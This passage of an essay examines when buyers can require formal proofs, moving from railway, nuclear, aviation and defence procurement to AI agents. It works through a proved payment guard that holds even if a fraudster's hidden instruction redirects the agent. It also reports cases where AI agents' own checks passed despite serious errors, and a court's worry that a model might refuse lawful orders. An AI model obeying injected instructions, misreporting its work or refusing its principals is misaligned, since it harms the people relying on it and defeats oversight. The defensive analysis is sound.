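Alstom has sold systems developed with B even more widely. CLEARSY's *Formal Methods in Action in the Railways* (2020) credits Alstom's Urbalis 400, a CBTC system with safety software developed in B, with more than 100 metros, 1,250 km of line and a quarter of the world CBTC market. The figures come from Alstom's own catalogue. They average about 12 km per "metro", so each "metro" must be a single line rather than a whole city network.

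According to CLEARSY, Alstom and Siemens both reuse their B models from one metro to the next as far as they can. This spreads the cost of a proof over many sales. CLEARSY also says B can be cheaper at the highest safety level because it needs only one model, while conventional development may need two independent teams to write the same program. CLEARSY sells the tool for B, but its argument is consistent with what Siemens reported.

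For its interlockings, Alstom tried model checking with tools from Systerel rather than extending its use of B, because it wanted a cheaper way to verify a growing amount of software. The trials succeeded, and by 2019 Alstom was working on a regular process. Ter Beek and colleagues list Amsterdam, Lusail in Qatar and Guadalajara in Mexico among the metros where Alstom has used these tools on its Smartlock interlockings.

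A railway that buys one of these products benefits from a proof it did not have to request. But unless the contract mentions the proof, the supplier can drop it from the next version, and the buyer may never see the assumptions behind it. The proof also covers only what the supplier chose to prove. On the Canarsie line, Siemens did not use the B method for the low-level input and output, the configuration files or the program's main loop.

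A supplier can benefit from formal methods even before it wins a contract. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, whose co-author Thomas co-founded the British software firm Praxis, describes the firm's bid to supply an air traffic information system to NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider. Praxis wrote a formal specification while preparing the bid, which led it to ask NATS over 100 questions. It then felt confident enough to bid for a project that cost more than its annual turnover, and to promise free repair of major faults for five years. Yet Praxis found such work hard to sell, because customers had to pay for much of it before they saw any benefit.

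### Darlington: no proof, no licence

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two independent computer systems that can shut down its reactors in an emergency. They were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to rely on software. The electricity company Ontario Hydro had written and extensively tested the software before the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was ready to judge it. *Parnas Tables*, a set of slides by Kelly, a retired engineer who worked on the verification, lists the board's concerns in 1987. The software functioned, but the board thought it had not been properly engineered. Nor was there an agreed, measurable definition of acceptable safety software. The company had already tried one verification method, which the board judged inadequate.

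The board asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes his procedure.

1. The companies that developed the software wrote a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do, in the form of tables.
2. A team of analysts turned every routine in the program into a table that related its inputs directly to its outputs.
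3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every mathematical difference.
4. The companies presented the results to the board in a meeting that an independent consultant chaired.

Suppose a routine subtracts an offset from the measured power, stores the result as x, and shuts the reactor down if x is greater than the limit. The analysts' table leaves out x and reads "shut down if power > limit + offset". If the table of requirements reads "shut down if power ≥ limit + offset", the two tables differ only when power equals limit + offset. The comparison team would find this difference even if a tester was unlikely to try that value, and somebody would then have to decide whether it mattered.

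The teams did almost all of this by hand. In Kelly's example, a routine with 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables. The full set, for 20,000 lines of Fortran and Pascal, filled 24 thick binders.

Kelly gives an estimate of about $18 million for the verification, presumably in Canadian dollars, and a total of "upwards of" $30 million. He explains that the company agreed to it, though "reluctantly", because a long delay would have cost more. The station had cost at least $8 billion, and at 8% a year the interest came to about $1.8 million a day. The estimated cost of the verification equalled ten days' interest, while a one-month delay would have added $54 million in interest. Wassyng and colleagues report that the company did have to wait, and that the delay was extremely costly.

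In 1990 the board granted a licence for a limited number of years. It was satisfied that the software would work safely, but it allowed no changes to the software and ordered the company to redesign it. The board feared that after any change it could not judge the software's safety without repeating the whole verification. Kelly complains that the company had spent over $18 million to prove the software correct and now had to rewrite it, with no increase in safety. He also objects that the proof ignored real issues such as the compiler and the timing.

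His complaint about the compiler and timing applies to many software proofs, including some in railways, but his complaint about the rewrite is less convincing. The proof showed that one version of the program matched its requirements, but the board was worried about every later version. A buyer that expects to keep a product for decades has the same reason to care how easily someone can redo the proof for a new version.

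The redesign went better. The company agreed the procedure with the regulator in advance and split the verification into smaller steps, first from requirements to design and then from design to code. The regulator examined only one "slice" through the finished work in detail, and the developers could not predict which slice it would choose. Wassyng and colleagues, who took part in the work, recommend this approach to other regulators. It would also suit a buyer with few specialists, provided the buyer had good reason to trust the supplier's staff and methods. However, Lawford and Wassyng complain that people still cite the first project's difficulty and cost to dismiss the use of tables altogether.

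### Proof for credit in civil aviation

Aviation authorities instead give developers an incentive to use formal proof. They judge airborne software against a guidance document, DO-178C. A 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers meet some of the objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. Developers must still run tests on the aircraft's computer. They pay for the proof themselves and recover the money only if it saves enough work elsewhere.

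Airlines play little part in this because they buy aircraft that an authority has already certified. No airline is known to have asked for a formal proof. A developer that finds tests cheaper can therefore ignore DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, without losing customers.

A regulator's power can discourage a buyer from accepting proof, even when the proof would help with the current project. When NATS was considering a new air traffic control system called iFACTS, Thomas attended a meeting where someone objected to using formal proofs as safety evidence because the regulator, once given such strong evidence, might always require it. NATS bought the system anyway, and the supplier developed it with formal methods.

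### The Ministry of Defence and Defence Standard 00-55

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to require formal methods across a whole industry. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces the ministry's standard to internal work in the early 1980s. The ministry issued a controversial draft in 1989 and an interim standard on "the procurement of safety-critical software in defence equipment" in 1991. Bradley (1993) says in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* that the standard "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential sector.

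The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced the interim version. According to Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, the 1997 issue called for formal specification and design, structured design methods, static analysis and testing. Contractors therefore had to do proofs as well as tests, so they would have found it harder to recover the cost of proof than Matra, which had been able to leave out unit tests on Météor.

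Some contractors could meet such a demand. *Is proof more cost-effective than testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes the development of SHOLIS, a safety-critical system that helps helicopters land on naval ships. The project involved roughly 150 proofs about the specification alone. It shows that such work was technically possible, but one project is little evidence of how most contractors responded.

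The requirement lasted until 2004. According to the catalogue entry for *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), the guidance that accompanied standard 00-55, a companion standard, 00-56, superseded the guidance in December of that year. Standard 00-55 returned as a separate document in 2014. The Ministry of Defence now sets objectives, such as defining the safety requirements and demonstrating that the product meets them. A contractor can propose a formal proof or another form of demonstration.

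It is not clear why the ministry made the change. Cost may have been one reason. The ministry may also have wanted to buy more commercial products, whose makers would not have redeveloped them for one customer. Escher Technologies reports that people often kept using the 1997 issue after it was replaced, because the new standard gave little detailed guidance on software. Escher sells verification tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but if it is right, some contractors found the old rules useful even when they didn't have to follow them.

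### The Orange Book's top class

The Orange Book, published in 1983, was the US Defense Department's scheme for rating how well a computer protected classified information. The ratings rose from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, "verified design". For an A1 rating, a computer maker had to write a formal specification of the security-critical part of its system and show, partly with an approved proof tool, that the specification agreed with a formal model of security. The proof covered the design and not the program. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that the drafts included a further class, A2, with formal verification of the source code. The final version reduced it to a speculative section.

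An evaluation centre in the National Security Agency (NSA) examined the products. Lipner's table for 1984 to 1998 lists 76 completed evaluations. Only four were at A1, while 32 were at C2 and 28 at B1. Fewer than four distinct products may have reached A1, because makers sometimes submitted several versions of one product.

Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5% more of the market than a B3 rating. That would add at most $1 million in profit on a product with $100 million in sales and a 20% profit margin, so proof and evaluation would have had to cost less than that to be worthwhile.

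Time was as much of a problem as money. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a defence network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment had a prototype secure system in 1984 but did not begin full field trials until late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was nearly obsolete, and many customers had replaced shared machines with workstations. Lipner, who managed the project and had earlier reviewed the Orange Book, cancelled the system in 1990 because he did not expect enough sales.

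Government buyers could therefore choose between a proved system and a newer, cheaper one with more functions. Some tenders started with strong security requirements and ended with a waiver. Each waiver reduced the market for A1 systems, which raised the price per copy and made the next waiver more likely. US export controls reduced sales further. Companies could have made up for the missing government orders, but they did not want the strict controls on classified data that came with the higher ratings.

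The officials who wrote the Orange Book were also not the people who needed working computers by a deadline. The scheme did not require agencies to buy A1 products. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", did require agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2. Lipner suggests that agencies complied largely by default. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies had little else to buy.

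Even a successful trial did not create a market. The NSA later asked Praxis to show that formal methods were practical by building Tokeneer, an experimental system that controlled access to a secure area. The NSA found no faults in the software and told Praxis that its team was the most productive it had ever seen, but Praxis won no further NSA projects and sold no verification tools as a result.

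### Did customers cause the uptake in railways?

RATP's staff and contractors give the operator much of the credit for formal proof in railways. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* says that Atelier B would not have been developed without RATP. CLEARSY benefits commercially from Line 14's reputation, but RATP did help pay for the industrial tool. It did not pay for all the earlier work, though. Jones and Thomas, in their history of formal methods in Britain, write that Jean-Raymond Abrial developed an earlier tool for B under contract to the oil company BP.

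Matra provides stronger evidence. In 1995 RATP required the company to use B, and about ten years later its successor at Siemens used the method for all its vital software, including software for New York. The British signalling business that Siemens later bought was still experimenting with proof two decades after its first trials. Both businesses had to prevent collisions and derailments, but only the French one had RATP as a customer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the French business made train control systems and the British trials concerned interlockings.

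The main counterexample is GEC-Alsthom's early use of the B method, for Calcutta among others. RATP may have influenced the company indirectly through SACEM, but is not known to have required it to use B.

One rival explanation is that railways are well suited to proof. This helps to explain why B lasted in railways while its use for software declined elsewhere, but not why Paris started so early, since trains collide and derail in every country. Engineers can state the main hazards in a sentence, and much of the software works with yes-or-no values and whole numbers. CLEARSY says that B suits programs that repeat a single cycle without interruption, and that nobody can in practice prove calculations with floating-point numbers, the usual way computers handle decimals.

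France also had an unusual group of researchers, toolmakers and suppliers who knew each other's work. Britain had plenty of research too. Jones and Thomas describe the Alvey programme, which spent £350 million (at 1982 prices) on information technology, including formal methods, from 1983 to 1987. Yet decades passed before Network Rail's projects used SafeCap regularly, so research alone was not enough. France might still have adopted formal proof without RATP's orders, since it had Abrial and at least one supplier already building tools.

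The European standards are a poor explanation for why railways began using formal proof, because EN 50128 appeared three years after Météor opened. The standard could have helped proof spread later, and Ter Beek and colleagues think it strengthened an interest that already existed.

Alstom and Siemens kept using B after RATP stopped requiring it, which suggests that RATP's demand was not their only reason for using it. No third large signalling supplier is known to have adopted B for its main products, so it is probably not the cheapest method for everyone. This evidence is partial, but it suggests that a customer's demand can get a supplier to take on the initial cost, after which the supplier has its own reasons to continue. It also fits Siemens's claim that B lowers its costs.

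RATP's demand for proof never fully disappeared, which weakens the test. A supplier that stopped using proof still had to expect RATP's laboratory to use it to look for faults. Ansaldo first supplied proofs in Paris, using RATP's tool. Ter Beek and colleagues list a later proof of an Ansaldo interlocking for Sweden's Trafikverket, and Duggan names Trafikverket among the buyers that required proof.

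Alstom's interlockings in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara would make a better test. If those contracts did not mention proof, Alstom chose it for its own reasons. It would also help to know when suppliers made their internal decisions, and to have a cost comparison from a firm using proof for the first time. On present evidence, RATP's demand probably explains why Matra adopted B and why a commercial tool existed by the mid-1990s. It explains less about the later spread of proof, which also depended on the nature of the software and on suppliers' savings.

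### When a buyer's demand is likely to hold

The successes and failures suggest six conditions. None is firmly established, because the evidence comes from a few projects that differed in many ways.

1. The buyer purchases repeatedly. Suppose a supplier must spend €20 million on tools and training before it can deliver a proof, and earns €6 million on each contract. It loses €14 million if it wins one contract but gains €4 million if it wins four. RATP renewed its metro line by line and could offer that prospect.
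2. The buyer accounts for a large share of the supplier's sales. Ter Beek and colleagues describe how railways moved from protected national markets to open ones. In a protected market, a supplier could hardly replace its national customer. The US Defense Department was a huge organisation, but computer makers had many other customers, and those customers did not want A1 systems.
3. The buyer is responsible for accidents. An operator that must answer for a collision has a reason to insist on proof even when it is inconvenient. An official who needs a computer quickly may see only the delay.
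4. The buyer can state the property it wants. The Orange Book's model of security did not allow a program that handled secret data to write it where a user with a lower clearance could read it. A program that prints documents at several levels of secrecy has to break this rule, so designers needed exceptions for trusted programs. Lipner reports that systems were unusable without such exceptions, but that the exceptions undermined the model. An earlier US defence network, Autodin II, even led to a court fight over what "formal specification" meant.
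5. The buyer has staff who can check the result, and they apply criteria that the supplier knew in advance. The Orange Book's evaluators were numerous enough, but they argued with makers for years about what its words meant. In 1988 one participant defined "security relevant" as anything "the evaluation community feels may be relevant".
6. The buyer can credibly refuse the product. RATP could keep running trains under its old signals while a supplier corrected a new system. An agency that had no other computer to buy, or no time to wait for one, could not hold out for A1.

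A buyer may not need all six. The Canadian regulator bought nothing from Ontario Hydro and had to hire an expert because it had no experience judging safety software. It still obtained the proof, because without its licence an $8 billion power station would have stood idle. But the regulator did not have to pay the $1.8 million a day in interest while it decided, whereas an operator that refuses its own new signalling bears much of the cost of the delay.

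## Whether buyers of AI systems could require proof

An organisation that buys or licenses an AI system for its own work could already require proof about some of the software around the model, such as a program that blocks unapproved payments. It could not get a useful proof that a large language model will behave well, because nobody can fully define good behaviour and proof tools cannot yet handle models of that size. The main US government memorandum on buying AI requires tests and access to the system, but not proof.

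### The model

A railway can state precisely the requirement that points must never move under a train. A hospital that buys an AI assistant for its doctors would like to require that it never give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on the patient, what the doctor already knows and changing medical opinion. The hospital can define narrower properties, such as that the assistant always admits to being a machine when asked, but even this is hard to state precisely because people can ask in so many ways.

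Researchers prove properties of neural networks, but mostly of small ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between proof tools. In a typical task, the tool receives an image classifier, one picture and a limit on how far each pixel may change. It must prove that no change within the limit alters the classifier's output, or find one that does. The winning tool settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have billions. That network was in a secondary track, for tasks that fewer than half of the teams had voted for.

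Some tasks went beyond small changes to one picture. The tools had to prove a safety property of simple control systems, each with two to six variables, for every state within fixed bounds. A buyer of a small neural controller with a few inputs could therefore reasonably ask for a proof.

The contest also included a much simplified version of the question of whether a chatbot admits to being a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the sentences into two classes. The tool has to prove that the small network gives the same answer for every list of numbers in a region around the reworded versions of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers or what the chatbot says next. A buyer who hears that a supplier has "formally verified" its chatbot should ask which network the proof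 covers.

In the main track, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. Whether a proof about a network holds may therefore depend on the buyer's hardware.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) states that existing proof techniques are "not readily applicable" to language models. It instead seeks limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, with a separate classifier or a person deciding what counts as harmful. Calculating this probability exactly would require accounting for every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^50 answers of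 only ten pieces.

A buyer can sample answers instead. If it collects 1,000 answers to one prompt and none is harmful, the standard formula that Nazeri and colleagues start from gives 99% confidence that the probability of harm is below 0.53%, or about one in 190. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below one in a million, the buyer would need about 5.3 million answers, all harmless. A differently worded prompt would need its own sample.

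Nazeri and colleagues' method searches for answers that a classifier judges harmful and adds up their probabilities. The model's true probability of giving such an answer must be at least this sum. A high sum could help a buyer justify refusing a model, but a low one can't justify accepting it, because the search may have missed harmful answers.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the main proof techniques work only on small networks so far, but that recent progress suggests proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. The buyer would still have to specify which properties it wants proved.

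### Programs that limit what a model can do

Buyers have a better chance of getting proof for agents, AI systems that act by calling other programs, such as a booking system or a payment service. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a common weakness of agents. A company writes its rules in a document and instructs the model to follow them, but the booking system carries out any correctly formatted call. If the model breaks a rule by cancelling a non-refundable reservation, the booking system processes the cancellation without reporting an error.

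A developer can put a guard between the model and the other programs. The guard checks each call the model proposes and allows or blocks it. It is ordinary software and can be short, with conditions that are either true or false, so it is much more like an interlocking than a language model.

Several groups have built such guards. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a tool that turns written policies into rules, for example that the agent may send money only to known recipients. Its guard relies on what users wrote and what other programs returned, never on the model's own output. For example, it treats a cancellation as confirmed only if there is a message from the customer confirming it. *VeriGuard* (2025) adds a proof that the guard's code meets its stated constraints.

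The work closest to the railway proofs is *Tether* (2026). It defines a policy as safe if no sequence of actions, however long, can lead from the starting state to a forbidden one. In one of its examples, the forbidden state is secret data reaching the agent. A language model writes a proof by induction that the policy is safe, and the proof assistant Lean checks it.

Someone still has to write the policy correctly, and *Tether* calls writing a realistic one "tedious and error-prone". *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) tries to automate this step with language models that translate written instructions into formal rules. On a benchmark of medical agents, its rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. But the guard does not enforce any instruction the translation misses, and a proof about the remaining rules would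 still succeed. A hospital would therefore need a person to compare the formal rules with the written instructions.

A guard is also limited to the facts it receives. In *ActGov* (2026), another part of the system first reduces the agent's history to a small set of records, and the guard decides from those records alone. If they leave out that an account number came from a stranger's email, the guard cannot apply any rule that depends on that fact.

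### Code and proofs that an AI writes

Proofs of ordinary software used to take so much work that buyers had a strong reason not to ask for them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Repairing the proof after one new feature was added took around a person-year. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had largely moved from formal methods to testing because formal methods were so hard to scale. He now thinks language models may change this, because they are good at writing proofs and a separate checker rejects any proof that is wrong.

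The results so far are good for small tasks and mixed for large ones. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models wrote proved code for 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for the purpose, but for only 26.8% in Lean. By July 2026, a general coding agent with no special proof tools could write complete proofs of whole lemmas, as *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 projects with several modules each. The best setup fully solved 27, and no setup fully solved ten of the others. The agents could write the individual proofs but had trouble organising a whole project. The benchmark contains few programs in which several things happen at once, which matters to a bank whose guard may receive two payment requests at the same time.

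Buyers should not accept an AI's own report that its proof is sound. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 44,653 lines in the proof language Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust to build programs that check other tools' answers. In every serious error the paper describes, the agent's own checks had passed. One comparison succeeded only because wrong file names left it with no files to compare, though in this case the agent assembling the work noticed the problem and reported it. Independent review and deliberately planted faults exposed the serious errors. A supplier offering an AI-written proof should therefore hand over files that the buyer can check with its own tools.

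### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover much more than a guard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that each AI system come with a mathematical model of how it affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. Above some level of risk, developers would have to show that their system is safe, as developers of critical infrastructure do.

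The main difficulty is modelling the world. ClearSy needed a book of assumptions for the Flushing line alone. A general assistant affects people's beliefs, money and health, and nobody has a mathematical description of those that an engineer could check. A factory robot or a power grid would be easier to describe than human society. Dalrymple and colleagues present a family of research directions and do not claim that developers can provide such guarantees today.

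Later work has had narrower targets. In 2026 the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency, invited teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Keystone, Donaldson's project under this call, concerns the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a model computes each word piece from its parameters and the preceding text by a fixed formula. A proof could show that the software follows the formula, but not that the answers are safe. A bank that shares a processor with other companies might still want a similar proof that no data can pass between customers.

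### A bank's payment agent

Suppose a bank buys an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, and asks for proof that no payment above €10,000 leaves without approval. The contract could state the property like this: for any payee and any amount above €10,000, the number of payments released never exceeds the number of approvals that authorised employees have given for that payee and amount.

The counting is necessary because, if the property required only that every large payment have a matching approval, the agent could pay the same €50,000 invoice twice on one approval.

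For each payee and large amount, the guard keeps a count u of unused approvals, which starts at zero. It follows three rules:

- If an authorised employee approves a payment, add 1 to u.
- If the agent requests a payment of €10,000 or less, release it.
- If the agent requests a larger payment, release it only if u is at least 1, then subtract 1 from u.

Let A be the number of approvals given so far and R the number of large payments released. The proof shows that R + u always equals A. All three start at zero. An approval adds 1 to both u and A. A large payment adds 1 to R and takes 1 from u. A blocked request or a small payment changes none of them. The equation therefore holds after any sequence of events. Since u never falls below zero, R can never exceed A.

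If the programmer forgot to subtract 1 from u, one approval followed by two requests would release two payments. A tester who tried one approved payment and one unapproved payment would see the right result both times.

This proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds even if the agent misreads an invoice or obeys an instruction that a fraudster hid in one. It still depends on assumptions about everything around the guard.

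1. Every payment goes through the guard. The bank's security staff can check that the agent has no password for the payment system, and can try to pay by another route.
2. Only authorised employees can create approvals. The agent must not be able to act through an employee's account, for example because it also has access to that person's email.
3. The payment system pays exactly what the guard checked. In much of Europe, "12.500" means twelve thousand five hundred. A guard that reads it as twelve and a half would release the payment without approval.
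4. The guard handles one request at a time. If two requests arrive together and both find u = 1, the guard may release both. This is the same kind of fault as in the first section's interlocking, and the supplier could prove its absence from the code instead of assuming it.
5. A restart does not bring back used approvals. The bank can test this by switching the guard off just after a payment.
6. The limit and the list of authorised employees are correct. These are the bank's configuration data, so the bank has to check them itself.

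The supplier would deliver the guard's source code, the property in formal notation, the proof files and the list of assumptions. The bank would check them much as a railway does. For example, it could delete the instruction that subtracts 1 and check that the proof then fails. The guard is far smaller than an interlocking, so the bank could hire an outside firm to do the checking.

The agent could still pay €50,000 without approval by splitting it into five payments of €10,000. The bank could close this gap with a second property, that unapproved payments total no more than €30,000 a day. Even then, an agent under a fraudster's control could send €900,000 in 30 days if nobody noticed. A third property could be that the agent pays only suppliers that the bank's staff have already checked.

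The agent could also mislead an employee into approving a false invoice, and the guard would then count the approval and release the money. The bank can reduce this risk by showing employees the original invoice and the bank's own record of the supplier instead of the agent's summary. The proof also does not cover late payments, and a guard that blocked every payment would satisfy all three properties.

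### When the model changes

AI suppliers replace their models often. The studies of AI-written proofs mention three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus within about 14 months: 4.1 in September 2025, 4.7 in July 2026 and 5.5 in November 2026. Test results for one version are weak evidence about the next, so a buyer that relies on tests has to repeat them after every update.

The payment proof still holds when the model is replaced, because it covers any request the agent could make. This is probably the best practical reason to ask for proof of the guard. The bank has to repeat the proof only when the guard changes.

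The bank must still check whether the update affects an assumption. A new version might bypass the guard through its own connection to a payment service, or write amounts in a different format. The bank therefore needs advance notice of new features.

An update can also weaken the protection even if every assumption still holds. Suppose one employee spends an hour a day on approvals. If the current model sends 20 requests a day, each gets three minutes. If a new model sends 200, each gets 18 seconds, and the employee will probably start approving them without reading. The bank could have the guard limit how many requests it passes on.

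If the agent runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may be able to change the model without the bank noticing. In that case, the contract should fix the model version and give the bank the right to return to the previous one. Changing the model does not affect the payment limit, but it can affect the quality of the agent's other work.

### What US federal buyers ask for

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a US government memorandum also known as M-25-22, sets out what federal agencies should require when they buy AI. It covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, but excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is a minor part.

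Agencies must, as far as practicable, test the systems on offer before choosing one. For independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not be able to see. Secrecy matters for tests because a vendor that knew the questions could prepare the system for them. It would matter less for a proof, which covers every possible case, because a vendor that prepares its guard for all of them has done what the buyer wanted.

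Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for an evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or repeat, if practicable.

The terms on changes to a system are weaker. Vought encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before installing a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also "consider" requiring notice of new features.

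The memorandum does not mention formal proof. It strongly encourages agencies to describe the results they want rather than how to achieve them, so an agency could probably include the payment property in a tender without breaking these rules.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, published a first draft of a proposed standard clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the draft covered data use, performance standards and changes to the system, and would have overridden the seller's own licence terms.

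The GSA narrowed the clause in June, and it now concerns language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version retreats from a broad right to use the system for any lawful government purpose. It also lets contractors leave trade secrets out of required documents, and gives them written notice and a chance to correct a breach before the government ends a contract for cause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) still described the clause as a proposal on 20 July 2026. The clause mainly covers data protection and intellectual property, and no summary of it mentions proof.

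The exception for trade secrets could make it hard for an agency to check a proof, because the agency would need the guard's source code and a supplier could call that a trade secret. The agency could avoid this dispute by asking in the tender for access to the guard's code but not the model.

### A hospital, a bank and a defence ministry

The previous section listed six conditions under which a buyer's demand for proof is likely to hold. The table applies them to three kinds of AI deployer. The entries are estimates, and individual organisations will differ.

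| Condition | Hospital | Bank | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys repeatedly | Seldom on its own | Yes, for many departments | Yes |
| Large share of the supplier's sales | No | Only for a small supplier | For defence contractors, but not for the largest AI developers |
| Responsible for the harm | Yes, to patients | Yes, for much of the money lost | Yes, though secrecy may hide failures |
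| Can state the property | For doses and access to records | For payments and access to accounts | For orders and permissions, but not for sound military judgement |
| Has staff who can check | Rarely | Some, and can hire more | Some, and can use contractors |
| Can refuse the product | Yes, while staff can work without it | Yes, while employees can still make payments | Yes, but less easily once operations depend on it |

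The bank is in the best position to require proof, because the properties that matter most to it concern numbers and permissions, and it loses money directly if they fail. The hospital can also state some useful properties, such as that an agent never orders more than the maximum dose of a drug unless a doctor has confirmed it, but it would have to rely on others to check the proof. The ministry has money and staff, but it is the most likely of the three to want assurance about judgement, which nobody can prove.

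None of them is a large customer for a leading AI developer. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian daily Adevărul, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. That money is not revenue, but it gives an idea of the company's size. A bank that paid Anthropic $20 million a year would take about 4,000 years to pay as much. The bank could not expect Anthropic to change how it develops its models in return for one contract.

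However, the bank can buy the guard from a smaller firm instead of asking the model's developer for the proof. For a firm with sales of €10 million a year, a €2 million contract is a fifth of its business. The bank could also write the guard itself, since it controls which requests its payment system accepts. A hospital may find this harder if an outside company runs its patient records, because that company would have to agree to put a guard in front of them.

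RATP could not separate the two, because the software that kept trains apart was the product it was buying. In this respect, an AI deployer that needs proof of only a narrow property has an easier task than a railway.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and a very large buyer, the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War), had a dispute in which both refused to give way. The department used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

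Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog article based on a court's opinion, recounts the events. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days.

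Anthropic went to court twice, under two different laws. In August a judge in California ruled for the company, finding "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and Anthropic free to refuse the Pentagon's terms (the newsletter Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

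In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, even if Anthropic had no bad intentions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

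The Pentagon did not get the contract term it wanted, and Anthropic lost the contracts. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure, and investors still bought its shares in November. So a leading AI developer can afford to refuse even the Pentagon, though refusing may be expensive and a smaller supplier might have given in.

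The Pentagon could also tell its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department, a power that other buyers lack. A bank unhappy with a supplier can only take its own business elsewhere. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions on use conflict with what the government needs. If so, suppliers to the US government will have less room to refuse its terms than suppliers to anyone else.

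The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is only indirect evidence of whether buyers could require proof, because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on use and did not ask for evidence of safety. Anthropic refused on principle, whereas a supplier asked to prove something about a guard would have to spend time and perhaps reveal some secrets, and could charge for both.

The court's reasoning shows why a ministry might want an assurance that no supplier can give. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority accepted that Claude's training could limit the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. To remove that worry, Anthropic would have had to prove that Claude never refuses a lawful order. This is a property of the model's behaviour, and "lawful" has no formal definition.

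Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A buyer worried about updates could install new versions only after testing them itself, but would have to maintain an older model in the meantime.

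### Buying and checking together

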